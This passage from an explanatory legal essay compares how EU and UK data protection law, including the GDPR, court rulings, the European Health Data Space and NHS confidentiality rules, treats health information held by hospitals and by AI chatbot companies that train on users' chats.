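The examples show that doctors' organisations also act commercially. Under Nissenbaum's test, a hospital that trades patients' charts for software fares no better than a company that trains on chats, though removing names counts in the hospital's favour. But the examples also weaken Khan and Pozen's objection. For-profit hospital chains answer to shareholders and still owe patients confidentiality, so a profit motive does not make such duties impossible.

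A hospital also employs people whose duties can conflict with its business plans, such as the pathologists who objected at Memorial Sloan Kettering. In *Biddle*, patients could sue the hospital for using their information to get its bills paid, without showing that it had broken a promise in a privacy policy. Employees of AI companies also raise objections, but an engineer who trains a model on someone's account of their back pain has no professional licence to lose and does not answer to a patient.

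## Is the difference as wide in Europe and the United Kingdom?

The difference is narrower there, at least in law, because the same law covers medical records and the data people give to chatbots. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since May 2018 and protects personal data whoever holds it. It binds a hospital in Lyon, the insurer that pays the hospital's bills, and any AI company that offers a chatbot to people in the EU, even if the company has no office there. The United Kingdom kept nearly the same text after it left the EU. If a patient copies a test result from a clinic's website into ChatGPT, the same law protects both copies.

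### Two legal grounds for health data

Under Article 6, an organisation needs one of six legal bases for every use of personal data: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal duty, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or "legitimate interests". Legitimate interests let an organisation use data for its own purposes, provided the use is necessary for those purposes and the person's interests do not outweigh them.

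Article 9 prohibits organisations from using health data, along with data on matters such as religion and sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. So an organisation that wants to use a message such as "My back has hurt since the car accident" needs both a basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

The EU's Court of Justice reads the GDPR's category of sensitive data broadly. In 2024 it held that an online order for a medicine can reveal health data even if the medicine needs no prescription. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not a company is trying to obtain it. A chatbot company therefore can't avoid the ban by arguing that it only wants to improve its model, though that argument might work in Nevada.

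### European clinics do not usually ask either

A clinic in Europe does not normally need the patient's consent to use a record for treatment. One of the Article 9 exceptions covers diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services. For the Article 6 basis, a public hospital can usually rely on its public task, and a private doctor on the contract with the patient or the legal duty to keep records. The result is close to HIPAA's permission for treatment, payment and operations. However, the Article 9 exception applies only if a person under a duty of professional secrecy handles the data or takes responsibility for it, a condition with no equivalent in HIPAA's text.

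Consent would be a poor legal basis for a clinic to use medical records. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, but, as HHS argued in 1999, someone who needs treatment can hardly refuse. People can also withdraw consent at any time, and a hospital could not honour a withdrawal if the law required it to keep the chart.

Patients in Europe and the United Kingdom have some firmer rights than those in the United States. A clinic must normally answer a request for a copy or a correction within one month, and the first copy is free. The GDPR's right to erasure does not override a legal duty to keep records. German doctors, for example, must keep a chart for ten years after treatment ends, so a patient there has little more chance of getting an old diagnosis deleted than a patient in Ohio.

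### What an AI company can rely on

OpenAI's European privacy policy gives legitimate interests as the legal basis for training on chats. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, examined this basis in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It accepted that a developer may use it if the developer pursues a lawful and clearly stated interest, needs the personal data to achieve it, and people's own interests do not outweigh the developer's. Whether they do depends partly on what people can reasonably expect and on what the developer does to reduce the harm. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the EDPB suggested an unconditional opt-out from the outset as one way to reduce it.

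An opt-out default can therefore be lawful in Europe for ordinary chats, such as one about a recipe. Regulators may fine a developer that fails the tests, or order it to delete the data and, in serious cases, the model.

The EDPB's opinion does not settle the matter for health chats because it excludes sensitive data, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes. Legitimate interests satisfy Article 6 but are not an exception under Article 9, and the exceptions a company might try do not fit well.

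| Exception in Article 9 | Could it cover training on a health chat? |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Yes, if the person clearly agrees to this particular use |
| Health care | Hardly. Training is not treatment, and no one under a duty of professional secrecy is responsible for the chat. |
| Data the person has "manifestly made public" | Not for a private chat |
| Scientific research | Only under an EU or national law with safeguards, and improving a commercial product is a poor fit |

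That leaves explicit consent, which a company cannot obtain through a setting that is on by default. The Court of Justice held in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not consent. Anthropic's August 2025 training setting would probably fail that test for health data, although a company can still use such a setting as an opt-out where legitimate interests are a sufficient legal basis.

Even answering the question about back pain requires one of the ten exceptions, and a contract with the user is not among them. A company can argue that a person who types a symptom and asks for advice has explicitly agreed to the use of the symptom to give that advice. This argument seems reasonable, but it does not cover training.

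Developers' best reply is that they cannot tell beforehand which data will include information about someone's health. In the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, regulators showed some sympathy with this for text that companies collect from the open web, drawing on a 2019 ruling about search engines, *GC and Others*. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, the ban might not strictly apply if the processing resembles a search engine's, the company did not intend to collect sensitive data, it could not easily have known in advance, and it takes measures to stop the data from spreading.

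The draft does not cover data from a company's own users. A chatbot company would also struggle to meet two of the conditions, because storing private conversations is not much like indexing public pages, and the company knows that people discuss their health with the chatbot.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The best-known court decision on AI training in Europe favoured Meta, which planned to train its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts from 27 May 2025 unless the users objected. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training, and the court refused on 23 May.

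The judges held that Meta did not need consent because training was a legitimate purpose, it required large amounts of data that Meta could not reliably anonymise, and a less intrusive method would not have worked as well, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. They also took into account that users had known of the plan since the previous year and could object. This was a summary ruling, and the consumer organisation could still bring a full case.

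The court also reasoned that a user who describes an illness in a public post has made that health information public, so the Article 9 ban does not apply. A chatbot company cannot rely on this reasoning, because someone who types "My back has hurt since the car accident" into a personal ChatGPT account has told only OpenAI.

The judges' reasoning about other people's data could matter more. If a user posts about a sister's depression, the sister has made nothing public, but the judges thought the ban would apply only once she asked for the information to be removed from the post or the training data. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that they were not entirely sure. If other courts agreed, the rule could extend to the many people who ask chatbots about a relative's illness, and the relative would have to find out about a private conversation before they could object.

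### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked the service. OpenAI restored it at the end of April after making several changes, including a form that Europeans could use to object to their data being used for training.

In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's privacy watchdog, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It had found that the company trained ChatGPT on users' data "without having an adequate legal basis" and had not told people enough about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also ordered OpenAI to run a public awareness campaign.

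The Court of Rome annulled the whole order on 18 March 2026 because the Garante lacked jurisdiction, and the court did not examine the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). Under the GDPR, a company with its main base in an EU country answers chiefly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no EU base when the breach happened, according to PPC Land, but it set one up in Ireland before the Garante reached its decision. So Europe's most prominent finding that a chatbot company lacked a legal basis for training no longer stands, and no court has ruled on whether it was right.

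The Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), is now the lead regulator for OpenAI as well as Google and Meta. In April 2025 it opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, but much of its AI work is advising companies before they launch a product. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of this supervision and covers the legal basis for AI and the right to object. Early advice can prevent harm that a later fine couldn't undo, but it produces few public rulings, so users can't easily tell whether training on health chats is lawful.

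### The EU's plan to write AI training into the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. One part would state expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Another would add an Article 9 exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training.

The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, changed their minds about the first part. Agence Europe reported their firm opposition in April 2026 under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A draft of 21 May still left the provision out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But the position the Council agreed on 21 October, announced in its *Digital rulebook* (2026), restored it as Article 88bis.

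Under the Council's text, as Cornelißen (2026) describes it in *Daten-Omnibus*, a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it uses, and people could object to any use of their data for AI, whatever its legal basis. Health data could remain in training data only as an incidental leftover. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, where that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

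For the person with the sore back, much would depend on the word "incidental". A developer that finds a stranger's diagnosis in a billion scraped web pages would have a good case that it collected the data incidentally. OpenAI would have a much weaker case for a feature like Health, which invites people to connect their medical records. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations fall somewhere in between. OpenAI left the EU and the UK out of Health's first launch in January 2026.

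People disagree about whether the change matters. The EDPB and the EU institutions' privacy regulator, the EDPS, argued in February that a special provision was unnecessary because companies can already rely on legitimate interests in some cases (EDPB and EDPS (2026)). They welcomed the exception for leftover sensitive data, with conditions. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, considers the provision a gain because legal uncertainty has held back European developers (*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026)).

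Max Schrems, who founded the Austrian privacy group noyb, called the proposal a "digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI*. The group argues that companies' interests would normally prevail, even for chats that people typed years ago, and that the promised safeguards merely repeat existing duties. It seems right about the safeguards. Its claim that almost any use would become lawful is harder to accept, because the balancing test would remain and the ordinary Article 9 ban would still cover health data that a company collects on purpose.

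None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, although noyb describes Germany as a supporter. Germany's objections seem to have concerned other parts of the package, such as cookies and trade secrets, more than AI training.

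### The European Health Data Space

The EU has already chosen reuse by default for hospital records. The European Health Data Space regulation, which entered into force on 26 March 2025, gives patients electronic access to their records and lets doctors in other member states read them. It also requires hospitals and other holders to make health data available for approved secondary purposes without asking each patient.

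A university or company that wants data will apply to a national "health data access body", which will check the purpose and issue a permit. The applicant will then work on the records inside a secure computer system. The records will be anonymised unless the applicant shows that the project needs more detail, in which case codes will replace the names. The applicant may take away only anonymous results.

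The approved purposes include scientific research, public health, official statistics, and training and testing AI systems for health care. A company could therefore use X-rays from several countries, including those of the patient with the sore back, to train a model to spot spinal fractures. Taking the finished model away could be harder, because the EDPB said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The developer may have to show that nobody could extract a patient's details from it.

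The regulation forbids applicants to use the data to:

- make decisions that harm a person or a group, such as refusing someone a job;
- exclude people from insurance or credit, or change their premiums;
- advertise or market anything;
- develop harmful products, such as illegal drugs or tobacco.

Applicants may not try to identify patients either. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. US law has no comparable list for de-identified charts. The European ban applies to data that an insurer gets through this system, but a life insurer can still ask people applying for a policy about their health directly.

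Patients may opt out at any time without giving a reason, and may change their minds later. Member states can override the opt-out for some public purposes, but not to let a company develop a product. An opt-out doesn't affect permits the body has already issued, much as turning off training in ChatGPT doesn't remove a chat from a finished model.

Most of the rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, but the rules for some data, such as genetic data, apply from March 2031. Patient summaries and electronic prescriptions must be available across borders by March 2029, and test results and images by March 2031.

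### Confidentiality and the NHS

In the United Kingdom, a hospital must comply with the common law duty of confidence as well as the UK GDPR. Under that duty, a doctor may share what a patient says only with the patient's consent, under a legal duty or power, or for a strong public interest. Courts and regulators accept that a patient implicitly consents to sharing for their own care, so a family doctor (GP) can send the back-pain notes to a specialist without a signature. Implied consent does not extend much further, and it did not cover the Royal Free's sharing of records with DeepMind, although the hospital had relied on it.

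A researcher who needs identifiable records and cannot practicably ask for consent can apply for "section 251" approval, which sets aside the duty of confidence for that project. This is similar to a HIPAA waiver, but a single independent national advisory group examines the applications, while in the United States each institution's board does so.

The care.data programme, which was meant to combine GP and hospital records in one national database, showed how much public trust matters in England. In January 2014 the NHS sent households a leaflet telling patients they could opt out. In a BBC poll a few weeks later, fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it. Newspapers then reported that an NHS body had earlier supplied 13 years of hospital data to a society of actuaries, who used it to help insurers price critical illness cover. The data did not include names, but few patients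 had expected this use. The NHS paused the programme in February 2014 and abandoned it in July 2016.

In *The social licence for research* (2015), Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods argue that care.data failed despite its legal authority because its organisers assumed public approval they had not earned. An AI company could fail in the same way if its terms allow more than its users expect.

The national data opt-out replaced earlier arrangements in May 2018. A patient in England can set it online or by phone, and it stops the NHS from using their confidential patient information for research and planning. It doesn't apply to the patient's own care, to uses that the law requires, or to data that no longer identifies anyone. More than three million people, a little over 5% of patients registered with a GP, have opted out. Over a million of them opted out in June 2021, after the NHS announced a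 new plan to collect GP records. The government postponed that collection without setting a new date.

The national opt-out has a large gap because it does not cover de-identified data. In May 2025, researchers on an AI project called Foresight announced that they were training a model on the de-identified records of 57 million people in England to predict patients' future illnesses. NHS England paused the project within weeks, after doctors' organisations complained that it used GP data collected for research on Covid-19. A US patient whose records were used in a similar project would have no opt-out either, but the project would be less likely to face a challenge that could stop it.

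### UK rules for AI companies

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR, and most of those changes took effect in February 2026. It created a short list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people, for which an organisation need not apply the balancing test. AI training is not on the list. The act also defines scientific research broadly enough to include commercial projects. An AI company could try to describe training as research, but it would still have to show a public interest and meet the act's safeguards to use health data on that ground. The act also allows the government to impose common data standards on the NHS's software suppliers, so that records can move more easily between systems.

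The UK regulator, the ICO, announced on 8 October 2026 that ten large AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had changed their data practices or promised to. According to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, the commitments cover clearer explanations of training and easier ways for people to use their rights. Heaton adds that the regulator accepts that some problems remain unsolved, such as how to remove a person's details from a model already trained on them.

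Jameson, a lawyer, writes that no Article 9 condition applies "neatly or generally" to developing a model with health data. The UK regulator examined the question alongside its October announcement but did not give developers a general solution.

English law may give chatbot users a protection that US law does not, because the duty of confidence can bind anyone who receives private information in circumstances where they should know it is confidential, not only doctors. A user might argue that a chatbot company owes this duty when it receives a message about an illness. The company would answer that its terms disclosed that it trains on users' messages. No English court appears to have decided the point.

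### Which differences remain under one law?

A single law helps users most when they seek a remedy. Anyone can complain to a regulator about a hospital or an AI company, and both face fines of up to €20 million (£17.5 million in the UK) or 4% of worldwide revenue. People can also sue for distress or lost money. The Court of Justice has held that the harm need not be serious, but the person must prove it occurred. By contrast, HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, and Washington's act lets people sue only if their business or property was injured.

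| | Hospital | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| May it use health data for its main service without explicit consent? | Yes, under the health care exception | Probably not, though asking for an answer may count as consent |
| Who owes a duty of secrecy? | The doctor and other staff, personally | The company, under data protection law and its own terms |
| Who approves use for AI training? | From 2029, a public body in the EU for data that the hospital must share. In the UK, often an advisory group if patients are identifiable. | Nobody in advance |
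| Can the person refuse training? | Often, through a national opt-out, but seldom for de-identified data | Yes, through the company's setting and the right to object |
| Can the person delete the data? | Rarely, because the hospital must keep records | Usually, but not from a finished model |

Hospitals and AI companies are subject to the same data protection law, so the remaining differences come from the patient's relationship with a doctor and the public institutions around a hospital. On training, the written law is stricter with the AI company, which would need explicit consent to use health chats, whereas a hospital can pass on records through an approved system unless the patient opts out.

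Companies have not followed the stricter reading of the law. OpenAI trains on Europeans' chats by default, as it does on Americans', and does not ask separately about chats that mention an illness. A user in Berlin who leaves the default setting on has a stronger legal complaint than one in Ohio, but OpenAI uses both users' messages about their health in the same way until a regulator or court enforces the difference.
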